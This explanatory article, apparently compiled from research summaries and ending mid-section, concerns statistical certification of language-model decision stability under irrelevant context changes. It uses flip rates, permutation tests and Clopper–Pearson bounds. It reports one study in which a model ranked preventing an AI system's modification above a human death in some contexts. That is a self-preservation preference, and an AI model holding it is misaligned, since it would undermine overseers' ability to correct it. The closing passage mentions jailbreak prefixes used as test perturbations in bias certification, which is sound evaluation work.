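# Can sampled outputs certify that a language model's decisions stay stable when the context changes?

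## What does it mean to certify that a model's decisions are stable?

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software that runs it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Many organisations now use these models to rank patients, classify borrowers or answer customers who want refunds, and feed the results into processes that act on them. The answers can change when the surrounding text changes in ways that should not matter, such as a reworded sentence or a stray personal detail. Certifying stability means making a precise claim about how far this can happen, with evidence that supports exactly that claim. The easiest evidence to collect comes from sampling, in which a tester sends inputs to the model, reads the outputs and counts the results.

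### Outputs, decisions and randomness

A model's context x is everything it reads before it answers: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, retrieved documents, tool results, and the request itself. The context determines a probability distribution p(y | x) over output texts y, and each run draws one y from it, so the same context can produce different outputs.

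*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of this randomness. The first is deliberate sampling, in which the software picks tokens at random and a setting called temperature controls how often it strays from the most probable one. The second is rounding, which can change the output for identical inputs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Because computers round, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends partly on which other users' requests the server is handling. In an example from the paper, "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499; a tiny rounding difference swaps their ranking, and the rest of the text changes as a result. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 therefore cannot assume that one run per context is enough. The paper also argues that engineers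 should not remove this variation by default, but that view is contested.

A decision is the part of the output that something else acts on. Formally, it is a function of y that maps many different texts to a few outcomes. Comparing the texts themselves is a poor substitute because, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can produce similar text while reversing its conclusion. The result also depends on which part of the text the function reads. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a Gemini model 100 times per setting to classify a borrower whose correct class was medium risk. Under one prompt, some responses opened with "High risk" and corrected themselves further down, so the model made errors if the first label was counted but scored perfectly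 if the whole response was. The first label is the right one to count if the bank's software reads only the first line.

### Three notions of stability, and how they disagree

A hypothetical refund assistant at an online shop answers every request with "approve", "deny" or "escalate" (to a human). In context A, a customer writes that headphones delivered 12 days ago have a dead earpiece and that she has lost the receipt. The shop's policy is vague about such cases. Context B is the same text plus one sentence saying that she is writing from a train.

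Stability could mean that the most likely decision is the same in A and B, or that the decision probabilities agree within a tolerance. That agreement is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. For decision probabilities P and Q, it equals ½ Σ |P(d) − Q(d)| and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Stability could also mean a low flip rate, which is the share of paired runs, one in A and one in B, that give different decisions. Here are invented probabilities of approve, deny and escalate, in that order, for two models the assistant might use.

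| | Context A | Context B | Most likely decision | Total variation | Flip rate, A against B | Flip rate, A against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | approve, then deny | 0.04 | 59% | 58% |
| Leaning model | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | approve both times | 0.35 | 42% | 10% |

For the leaning model, the distance is ½ (0.35 + 0.32 + 0.03) = 0.35. Each flip rate is one minus the chance that two draws agree, assuming independent runs.

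The undecided model fails the first test because its most likely decision changes, yet mentioning a train hardly affects it. Its flip rate is high, but it would be almost as high if the tester ran context A twice and compared the results. The leaning model passes the first test but is much worse, because about one customer in three loses her refund when a train is mentioned.

Measurements on real models show the same disagreement. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model for the best music album ever, 50 times per condition. At the lowest temperature they tried, telling the model that the user was Nigerian did not change its most common answer but moved the distribution of answers by 0.20. Telling it the user was American moved the distribution by 0.54 and changed the most common answer. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote decision scenarios without changing the facts,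 then recorded whether the majority decision flipped and whether the probabilities shifted by a large amount (a total variation of 0.15 or more). In Llama-3.1-8B, plain paraphrases flipped 18.0% of decisions in one comparison, and 14.1 of those 18.0 percentage points came with only a small shift. Rewrites that stressed particular values flipped 39.9%, and 30.5 of those points came with a large shift, but a flip count alone does not separate flips with small shifts from flips with large ones.

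Small shifts flip decisions when the model was already close to choosing the other option. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), which tested models that read both images and text, found flips concentrated among the cases with the smallest original margin. But *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 often reversed their decisions when emotional or consequentialist material was added to a scenario, even though they were highly decisive on the original scenarios.

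For a single pair of contexts, a low flip rate is the strictest of the three requirements. If the runs are independent, the flip rate is at least the total variation distance, and when it is under one half, the most likely decision is the same in both contexts. But testers usually report flip rates averaged over many requests. If 3 requests in 100 reverse every time and 97 never do, the average flip rate is 3%, but the total variation distance for those three requests is 1. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that give in to pushback, concludes that a flip rate has no fixed meaning apart from the settings that produced it, and recommends a matched control alongside it.

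*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) notes that a bound on the total variation distance between two distributions still holds after any function is applied to their outcomes. So if the distributions of full texts in A and B are within 0.05 of each other, the distributions of decisions are too. But two contexts can produce quite different wording and identical decisions, so it is worth testing the decisions directly.

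### Why one run cannot show instability

A trace is the record of one run (input, output and any actions taken). One trace is enough to show a violation of some rules, such as "Never promise more than €200", which a single message can break. Detecting instability takes more than one trace, because a denial sent to the customer on the train reads exactly like a denial she would have received anyway. Only a comparison with context A can show that the train mattered. Stability is therefore a relational property, meaning one defined by comparing two or more runs.

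Computer scientists call these hyperproperties. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) defined a trace property as a set of traces and a hyperproperty as a set of trace properties, and showed that hyperproperties can express security policies that trace properties cannot. *CertiFair* (2022) applies the idea to fairness in neural networks. A counterexample there is a pair of inputs with their outputs, so the method joins two copies of the network and verifies the joint network. Robustness around one fixed input is an exception. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) classes it as an ordinary trace property, since the reference decision is already known and each new run only has to match it.

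A tester gets the second run by replay, which means sending the same request again with part of the context changed. If the model were deterministic, one replay could prove a violation. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that when outputs are random and both contexts can produce the same outcomes, no finite number of runs proves beyond all doubt that the distributions differ. Distinguishing identical distributions from ones at least ε apart in total variation, at a fixed error rate, takes a number of replays proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε from 0.10 to 0.05 quadruples the number of replays.

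Comparing totals instead of paired decisions can't certify stability either, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant stories to approve-or-deny cases and found that the decision flipped in 194 of 6,734 pairs. Of those flips, 106 went from approve to deny and 88 from deny to approve, so total approvals fell by only 18.

### Which changes ought to matter

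An assistant that escalates every case is perfectly stable but useless. If the headphones arrived 45 days ago and the policy allows 30, the decision should change, and a test that rewards only stability would penalize the model for changing it. Real systems do err toward too much stability. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models that grade text. On average, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not affect it, but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that should.

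So a tester needs two sets of context changes. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds both for criminal law. A defendant's wealth or the style of the narration should not affect the verdict, but intent, the severity of harm or a claim of self-defence may properly change it. The paper measures invariance as the share of irrelevant changes after which the decision stays the same, and alignment as the share of material changes after which it differs. Because even a change to a wrong answer raises the alignment score, correctness has to be checked separately, and Chen and colleagues do score whether the model picked the right statute.

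Someone has to decide which set each change belongs in, and the model's behaviour can't settle that. In Chen and colleagues' case, the governing law determines it. Dwork and colleagues, writing about decisions such as which credit card to offer, want a public measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and deliberately don't leave the choice to the company doing the classifying. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, add the procedural condition that whether a variation counts as reasonable must not depend on whether the recommendation stays the same under it.

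For the refund assistant, whoever owns the refund policy is the natural person to write the list, and they should do so before anyone runs a test. The train is an easy case, but ten years of loyal custom is harder because some shops would count it and others would forbid counting it. A certificate depends on these judgements, and more sampling can't correct a bad one.

### One context, an average, or every context

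A stability claim can cover a single context and an altered version of it, such as A and B above. It can cover an average over a context distribution, which is a stated random procedure for drawing test contexts, such as inserting a random sentence from a list of 200 irrelevant ones into a random ticket from last quarter. It can also cover every context in a set, for example by stating that no sentence on the list, inserted into any ticket, moves the probability of approval by more than 0.05.

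Existing tools differ in which of these guarantees they give. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds that hold with certainty for one prompt, then samples prompts to give a statistical guarantee over a distribution. *Lumos* (2025) works with averages. Its claims have the form "the probability of a safe response, over this distribution of prompts, is at least 0.99", and the evidence is a count of successes among independent draws. Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition is of the last kind. It requires that, for every pair of people, the distance between their outcome distributions not exceed the distance between the people.

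Evidence for a narrower claim does not carry over to a wider one. A thousand replays with the train sentence give a precise estimate of that sentence's effect in that ticket, but they don't show what happens when a customer mentions a divorce. An average over many tickets covers the divorce only to the extent that the sampling procedure produces it. A low average flip rate can also hide individual contexts that always flip the decision. If one context in a thousand reverses the decision every time and the rest never do, the average flip rate is 0.1%, and a tester who draws 500 contexts at random has about a 61% chance of never meeting a bad one. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) makes the general point about Dwork and colleagues' condition, stating that it is information-theoretically impossible to guarantee the condition for all pairs from samples. In the other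 direction, a bound that holds for every context in a set also holds for any average over that set.

A claim about every context in a set can go wrong if the set is defined by closeness. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) observes that if all neighbouring inputs must give the same output, the network must give the same output everywhere. For example, if the delivery date in a refund request is moved back one day at a time, each change is small, but the right answer changes between day 30 and day 31. The set therefore has to be defined by which changes are irrelevant under the policy, rather than by how small they are.

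### Access, and what a certificate contains

How much a tester can establish also depends on what they can see. Many commercial services only let testers send inputs and read outputs. This output-only access is enough to use Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method.

Some services also provide token probabilities. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) converts the log-probabilities of a grading model's possible verdict tokens into decision probabilities. For the refund assistant, one query could then return 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, which would take hundreds of sampled runs to estimate well. But if the model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities apply only to that reasoning, and the next run may produce different reasoning.

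Access to internals means being able to read the model's weights and intermediate computations. Hwang and colleagues used this access to look for where flips arise. In a Qwen model, the flipped and unflipped cases diverged in the middle-to-final layers.

A certificate is a claim about behaviour that states its scope, its assumptions and, if it is statistical, its confidence level. For the refund assistant, it might read: "This certificate covers model version 3.2 at temperature 0.7 with the system prompt of 1 October. The contexts are last quarter's tickets, each run with and without one random sentence from the attached list. The decision is whichever of the three labels appears first in the reply. Decisions differed in 25 of 1,000 independent pairs. With 95% confidence, the flip rate over this distribution is at most 4%."

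Each item in a certificate can fail. Garcia-Lorite and Merino concede that nobody can verify independence between runs on a closed model accessed through a commercial interface. Joshi and colleagues warn that a provider may release a new model under an old name without announcing it. Some documents called certificates also lack a confidence level. Vardi and Sedoc's "reliance certificate" records how many probes the tester ran and how many reversed the recommendation. Its first tier passes a model that shows no reversal in ten repeats, so a model that departs from its reference answer in 5% of runs would pass about 60% of the time. Vardi and Sedoc say that passing shows only that no violation turned up among the probes examined.

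The first line of the refund certificate names the system, and it is the easiest line to overlook. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which derives certificates for models that check other models' outputs, lists what must stay fixed between certification and use: the weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts. If the shop rewrites its system prompt in November, or the mix of requests changes at Christmas, someone has to rerun the test.

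## How much do decisions change with the context, and how is a change told from chance?

Suppose the refund assistant approves the headphone request with probability 0.9, where "deny" and "escalate" both count as not approving. Two independent runs on the same context then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the sentence about the train lowers the probability to 0.8, a run with the sentence and a run without it disagree 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the time. If a tester reports this as a 26% flip rate, 18 of those points come from the assistant's own randomness and only 8 from the added sentence.

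A tester should at least subtract the rate of disagreement among runs in context A from the rate between runs in A and runs in B, but this isn't always enough. If the assistant approves with probability p in A and q in B, the difference is (p − q)(2p − 1), which is zero when p = 0.5. So if the assistant approves half the time in A, its runs in A disagree 50% of the time both with each other and with its runs in B, whatever the approval rate in B. The difference can also be negative. If B raises approval from 0.8 to 0.9, runs within A disagree 32% of the time and runs across the two contexts only 26%. Comparing the two approval rates directly is safer.

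### How many runs it takes

The usual way to compare two rates is to run the assistant n times in each context and test whether the shares of approvals differ by more than chance would explain. A two-sided 5% test gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where the true rates are equal. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and testers commonly aim for 80%. The number of runs per context is then roughly

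n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For 0.9 against 0.8, this is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200.

| Approval in A | Approval in B | Flip rate, A against A | Flip rate, A against B | Runs per context (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 18% | 26% | 200 |
| 90% | 85% | 18% | 22% | 700 |
| 90% | 89% | 18% | 18.8% | 15,000 |
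| 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 400 |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20 |

The last row shows the blind spot described above. About twenty runs per context are enough to detect the change from the approval rates, but it would not show up in the flip rate no matter how many runs were made.

With 20 runs per context, a tester has about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of stability. Whether a one-point difference is worth detecting with 15,000 runs depends on the shop. If 100,000 requests a year contain a remark like the one about the train, a one-point difference amounts to 1,000 refunds a year.

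Testing many changes at once requires more runs. If the tester tries all 200 irrelevant sentences on the list at the 5% level, about 10 will look harmful even if none has any effect. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.66 and the number of runs needed per context from 200 to about 500.

### A test for free text

To compare approval rates, software must be able to read a decision from each output. It can't do this for many outputs, such as a treatment recommendation written in prose. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a four-step test for such outputs that requires access only to the model's outputs.

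1. The tester draws k independent outputs from the original context and k from the altered one.
2. An embedding model converts each output into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is the similarity of the two texts. The similarities among the original outputs form a set P₀, which records how much the replies vary on their own. The similarities between each original output and each altered one form a second set, P₁.
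3. A single number T measures how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P₀‖M) + ½ KL(P₁‖M). Here M is the average of the two distributions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. T is zero when the distributions are identical, and it serves as the effect size.
4. The tester pools all 2k outputs, splits them at random into two groups of k, and computes T again. If the altered context has no effect, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary, so the real T should look like the shuffled ones. After B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real T) / (1 + B).

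If 19 of 999 shuffles give a value of T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 20/1,000 = 0.02. The shuffled values form the null distribution, which is the range of T values to expect, and how often, when the context has no effect. The tester has to shuffle the outputs rather than the similarities, because each output appears in many pairs, so the similarities are correlated. Shuffling needs no new queries to the model, which are usually the main cost.

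With enough runs, even a trivial shift produces a tiny p-value, so a small p-value doesn't show that the shift is large. T measures the effect size, but a shop can't convert a divergence of 0.1 into a number of lost refunds.

### What the similarity measure can hide

The test can detect only differences that appear in the similarities. Rauba and colleagues say that a failure to reject means no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen measure, not that the two output distributions are identical. They consider this an advantage, because "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as the same answer.

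That works if the embedding preserves the differences that matter, which the paper assumes. Two courteous 150-word replies to a refund request could differ only in whether they say "able" or "unable", and a general-purpose embedding may place them close together even though the decisions are opposite. The test may also detect a clear shift when only the tone of the replies has changed.

The tester could define similarity as 1 when two replies contain the same decision and 0 when they don't. This solves both problems but brings back the blind spot. P₀ then gives the agreement rate between runs in A, and P₁ gives the rate between runs in A and runs in B. If the assistant approves half the time in A and always in B, both rates are 50% and the test doesn't detect the change. Running the test again with B as the original context would reveal it, since runs in B always agree with each other. But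 when the decision has fixed labels, comparing the approval rates is easier.

Rauba and colleagues also used the test to check whether models respond to the right changes. They altered some conditions that should affect the output and others that shouldn't, then compared the p-values. Each model's score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a relevant change gets a smaller p-value than an irrelevant one, so guessing would give 0.5. Mistral 7B scored 0.65, Phi-3 mini 0.56 and a small model called MagicPrompt 0.43. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes, the test flagged 23% of the relevant ones for Mistral 7B and 4% for GPT-3.5. These low figures could mean either that the models did not respond to relevant changes or that the similarity measure did not detect their response. The models are also old and mostly small.

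### Context effects measured against a baseline

Published flip rates are most informative when the same study also measures how often decisions change for trivial reasons. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured both when many items are put into one prompt and the model gives a verdict on each, which companies commonly do to save money. For the shop, this would mean putting 25 refund requests in each prompt, so each customer's context would include the complaints of 24 other customers.

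The study gave five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters three tasks of 2,000 items each: judging whether social-media comments are harmful, grading students' short answers, and rating reviews from one to five stars. Each model judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly arranged into batches three times. The models always chose the most probable token, so only the prompt or rounding could change a decision. For comparison, Xie and Alanwar also renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time, which changes only the rounding. Rewording a rubric also affects models that judge other models' outputs.

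On the harm and grading tasks, a new random arrangement changed 11–22% of decisions, depending on the model and task. The largest of the three baselines changed 4.2–8.4%, and rounding alone changed 0.5–2.1%. For example, Qwen3-4B marked a student's correct answer "correct" when grading it alone but "partial" in two of the three random batches, with a probability of at least 0.85 each time.

These changes in decisions hardly affected accuracy. Measured by the same kind of area under a curve, but against human labels, accuracy differed from that of single-item grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. A company that checks only its error rate can miss changes in two-way decisions, because the errors can move to different items without changing in number. If two arrangements each produce errors on 30% of the items, the flip rate is 0% when the errors fall on the same items and 60% when they fall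 on entirely different ones.

Xie and Alanwar also explain how a weak influence can flip many decisions. Suppose each decision depends on whether a hidden score passes a threshold, and the scores follow a bell curve with the threshold at the median. If the context accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores, two random contexts lead to different decisions for 4.5% of items. If it accounts for 10%, they differ for 14.4%. The flip rate grows with the square root of the context's share of the variance, so an influence too small to notice in the scores can still noticeably change the decisions. This is a model of the data, but for most of the flip patterns it was not fitted to, its predictions had an average error below one percentage point.

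Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. Each model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. With 15 countries and 20 repetitions in each order of the options, each model received 126,000 prompts. For every model, trait and pair of tasks, the researchers tested at the 5% significance level whether the choices differed between the two tasks.

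Decisions changed significantly with the context in 37% of the 300 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 5%. The baselines come from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. For that model, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about what chance would produce. The paraphrase result may well be due to chance too, since 30 independent tests with no real effect would give three or more false alarms about 19% of the time.

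But the share of tests that are significant depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the effect. The effects in this study were moderate. The gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries moved by an average of 1.9 positions for subjective traits and 0.4 for objective ones.

These changes may not all be irrelevant, either. A video script might reasonably express different tastes from a news article, so a shift in which country has "better vibes" isn't clearly a fault. Life expectancy and democracy are better test cases, and 31% of the comparisons on those two traits also differed.

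### Can a correction remove the effect?

The evidence is discouraging for two ways a company might correct for the effect of context. If a context only adds noise, the company could run each item in several contexts and take the majority decision. If it adds a constant shift, the company could measure the shift once and subtract it.

Xie and Alanwar had each batch judged in nine different orders and took the majority vote for every item. When they compared two arrangements with different neighbours, 52–60% of the original flips remained, and the voting took nine times as many model calls. A vote over orders can't remove the influence of which items share the prompt. It also removes flips slowly, because each vote discards how far the score was from the threshold.

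Taking a majority vote over fifteen entirely different batches also averages out the effect of the neighbours, but the result can still differ from the decision made on the item alone. The decision from a single random batch differed from the single-item decision on 10.9–19.8% of items, and the majority vote differed on 8.4–17.8%. Some of these differences came from a general change in strictness. Gemma-4, for example, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them alone and 31% in batches. After the researchers adjusted the threshold so that batches flagged as many items as single prompts did, 7.9–13.5% of the decisions still differed.

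The decision a model makes when it judges an item alone is not necessarily correct. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority decision across fifteen batches matched the human label on more than half of the disputed items. The experiments do show that earlier text has a causal effect on decisions. When the researchers stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and swapped in another batch's earlier verdicts, 7–23% of decisions changed. Swapping in the other batch's texts changed 9–26%. The researchers recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt.

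Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested whether context acts like a constant shift. They gave five open models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair", and had them choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun many times. Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender. Some runs began with another sentence in which "her" or "his" referred to the customer, which is no evidence about the mechanic's gender either. Two other conditions began with an unrelated sentence that contained no pronoun.

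The customer's pronoun affected which pronoun all five models chose for the mechanic, and a feminine customer pronoun had the larger effect. Unrelated sentences had less effect, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where they mattered about as much. The added sentences would also change the result of a bias test. Without them, four models' choices correlated with human ratings of how stereotypically feminine each role is. Adding them removed the correlation everywhere except in Llama, which kept a weaker one when the customer's pronoun was masculine.

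A model that tended to repeat the last pronoun would produce shifts like these, and a tester could allow for that. To check whether such a tendency could explain the shifts, Kumar and colleagues applied a method called Contextuality-by-Default to 180 pairs of sentences. The method first allows for changes in how often each answer occurs on its own in each context. It then checks whether one fixed set of underlying tendencies, merely shifted by the context, could produce the combinations of answers that remain. No such set exists for 19% of the pairs in Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% in Llama, 27% in GPT OSS 20B, 39% in Gemma 3 12B and 52% in Phi-4.

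These percentages count the sentence pairs that "a fixed tendency plus a shift" fails to describe in at least one order of the two options, so they are not flip rates. In GPT OSS, more than a quarter of the pairs failed this way when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun came first. Part of the result may therefore come from the question's format. The task is also extreme, because neither pronoun is right and GPT OSS was close to 50/50 on many sentences to begin with.

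Even with those reservations, the result is a reason not to reuse corrections. If a shop finds that the train lowers approval by ten points in one ticket, it can't assume that adding ten points will fix another.

### Decisions that hardly move

Decisions were fairly stable on one task in the same batching study. Models rated reviews, and the decision was whether a review deserved at least four stars. A new arrangement changed 2.9–3.9% of these decisions, only 1.4–2.0 points more than the largest baseline. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar had set a criterion for claiming that the effect was general. The star ratings did not meet it, so the authors limit the claim to judgements with real ambiguity. The models agreed much better with the true labels on reviews than on the other two tasks, so fewer items were borderline.

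Stability also depends on what counts as the decision. A new arrangement changed the exact number of stars for 16–21% of reviews, but most of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold. A company that publishes the exact rating would see far more changes than one that only separates good reviews from bad.

Trhlik and colleagues found something similar when they had models choose between 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war. The overall ranking barely depended on the context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings). But some important preferences did change. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI system above preventing one human death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and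 for none in the other three contexts.

The study also compares the implied exchange rate between two outcomes, such as lives and money, across contexts. It reports that for the median pair of outcomes, the highest of five estimates was 2.47 times the lowest. Random error alone would make this ratio greater than 1. The average ratio between two contexts was 1.55.

The strongest evidence for stability comes from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models on three tasks from experimental psychology. In the first, the player draws from four decks of cards and has to learn which earn the most in the long run. In the second, the player bets on where a coin is hidden, with the odds shown. In the third, the player matches cards by a rule that changes without warning. To check robustness, the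 researchers changed the temperature, rescaled the points, moved the tasks into economic or medical scenarios, and assigned the model an age, gender, ethnicity or attitude to risk. The patterns of decisions stayed "qualitatively unchanged" across 19 variants of each of the first two tasks and 15 of the third.

This should be some evidence of stability, since the variants include larger changes than a remark about a train. But the robustness check used only GPT-4o, with ten repetitions per variant. By the formula above, comparing ten runs with ten others can reliably detect a change in a yes-or-no outcome only if it is about as large as a fall from 90% to 40%. Many individual choices can also change while the pattern over a whole game stays the same. And some variants included instructions to be cautious or to take risks, which arguably should have changed how the model bet.

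These results fit the finding in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* that flips are concentrated among close calls. For the shop, this suggests using most of the test runs on requests like the lost receipt, where the policy is vague. But a model's confidence only partly predicts which requests are close calls. In the batching study, items that a model judged with high confidence on their own still flipped 6–21% of the time on harm and grading.

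### Larger and newer models

Larger models do somewhat better on batching, but not reliably. Xie and Alanwar repeated the harm and grading tasks on four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and a new arrangement changed 5.9–14.6% of their decisions. Within the Qwen3 family, renaming labels changed 24.2% of decisions at 1.7 billion parameters but only 1.1% at 8 billion. The effect of batching fell from 24.0% to 12.9% by 4 billion parameters and then stopped falling. A developer who tests only trivial rewording, such as renamed labels, could therefore wrongly conclude that a larger model's decisions are stable.

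In the study of deployment contexts, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the least stable. It had significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. Five models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but they are some evidence against the idea that more capable models are more stable.

In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) built agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in any of these experiments. The study kept the model fixed and varied its instructions and materials. A "poor" context had a vague role and weak guidance on tools. A "structured" one added clear roles, tool descriptions and reference documents, and a "hardened" one also added rules on refusing, escalating and confirming. Each of the 300 evaluations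 ran for 25 turns, with adversarial pressure on the agent.

Moving from the poor to the structured context raised the average overall score from 3.15 to 5.49 and cut critical failures from 4.11 to 1.33 per evaluation. This improvement is one reason engineers propose structured prompts as a remedy for instability. Moving from the structured to the hardened context lowered the score to 5.16 and raised critical failures to 1.56. Bousetouane attributes the decline to extra caution, but the difference is small enough that we would need to know how much results vary between repeated runs before attributing it to the change in context.

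The scores come from a panel of language models in software made by Bousetouane's company, so they need independent confirmation. More basically, the three contexts contain different relevant information. An agent with a reference document should answer differently from one without it, so a better score is not evidence of instability.

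## What does a certificate computed from sampled outputs say?

Significance tests like those in the previous section can show that a remark about a train affects the refund assistant. They don't give the shop an upper limit on how often irrelevant remarks change decisions, and a certificate needs such a limit. A tester can compute this limit in five steps.

1. Specify the context distribution. Here, each draw consists of a random ticket from last quarter and a random sentence from the list of 200 irrelevant ones.
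2. Fix the pass condition. A pair of runs passes if the assistant makes the same decision with the sentence and without it.
3. Draw n pairs of contexts independently, picking a new ticket and a new sentence each time.
4. Run the assistant once on each context and count the pairs that fail. Call this number k.
5. Compute an upper bound on the flip rate from n and k.

Each pair counts as one observation, so 300 pairs give 300 observations even though they take 600 runs. The bound depends only on n and k, not on the number of possible pairs. If the shop received 40,000 tickets last quarter, there are 8 million possible pairs, but the bound would be the same with 8 billion.

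### From a count to a bound

Testers usually compute the bound with a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It rules out every flip rate that would make such a low count improbable.

Suppose that none of the 300 pairs flips. If the true flip rate were 2%, the chance of this result would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the tester rules out 2%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, so 0.5% remains possible. The upper bound u is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

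(1 − u)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so u ≈ 1.0%.

If 3 pairs flip, the tester adds up the chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 or 3 flips and again looks for the rate at which the total is 5%:

Σ C(300, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3, so u ≈ 2.6%.

Here C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 300 pairs flip.

| Pairs | Flips | Observed flip rate | Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
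| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.2% |

Reversing the calculation gives a lower bound by ruling out flip rates so low that this many flips or more would be improbable. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so 3 flips in 300 give an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

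The 95% means that if many testers followed these steps, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct. It isn't the probability that this assistant flips in less than 1% of pairs, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

### What a flip includes

The bound also includes flips caused by the assistant's own randomness. If many tickets flip 18% of the time by chance, like the headphone request in the previous section, the shop can never get a bound near 1%, even if irrelevant sentences have no effect.

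The flip rate between independent runs can overstate the total variation distance but never understates it, so an upper bound on the average flip rate is also an upper bound on the average distance. With 0 flips in 300 pairs, the shop can claim that irrelevant sentences move the decision probabilities by at most 1.0 percentage points on average.

The tester could remove most of the assistant's randomness by running each context 15 times and comparing the majority decisions. If the assistant approves a ticket 90% of the time, the majority decision would almost never flip by chance. But testing 300 pairs would take 9,000 runs, and the certificate would cover majority decisions, while a customer gets the decision from a single run.

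### One observation per set of demographic variants

A pass condition can cover more than two runs. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMCert-B, a method for checking whether a model treats demographic groups differently. Its basic unit is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man's job and the same request about a woman's.

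For each observation, the tester draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set. The model answers each prompt separately. A program called a bias detector then evaluates all the answers together and returns 1 if it finds bias and 0 if it doesn't. This result is one observation, however many answers the set contains. Fifty prefixes give fifty observations, and the Clopper–Pearson method turns these into a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased set of answers.

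Chaudhary and colleagues used three kinds of prefix. The first was a string of 100 random tokens. The second was a jailbreak (a text designed to get around a model's safety training) with instructions from another jailbreak randomly inserted and about 1% of the tokens replaced. The third was made by adding noise to the jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals.

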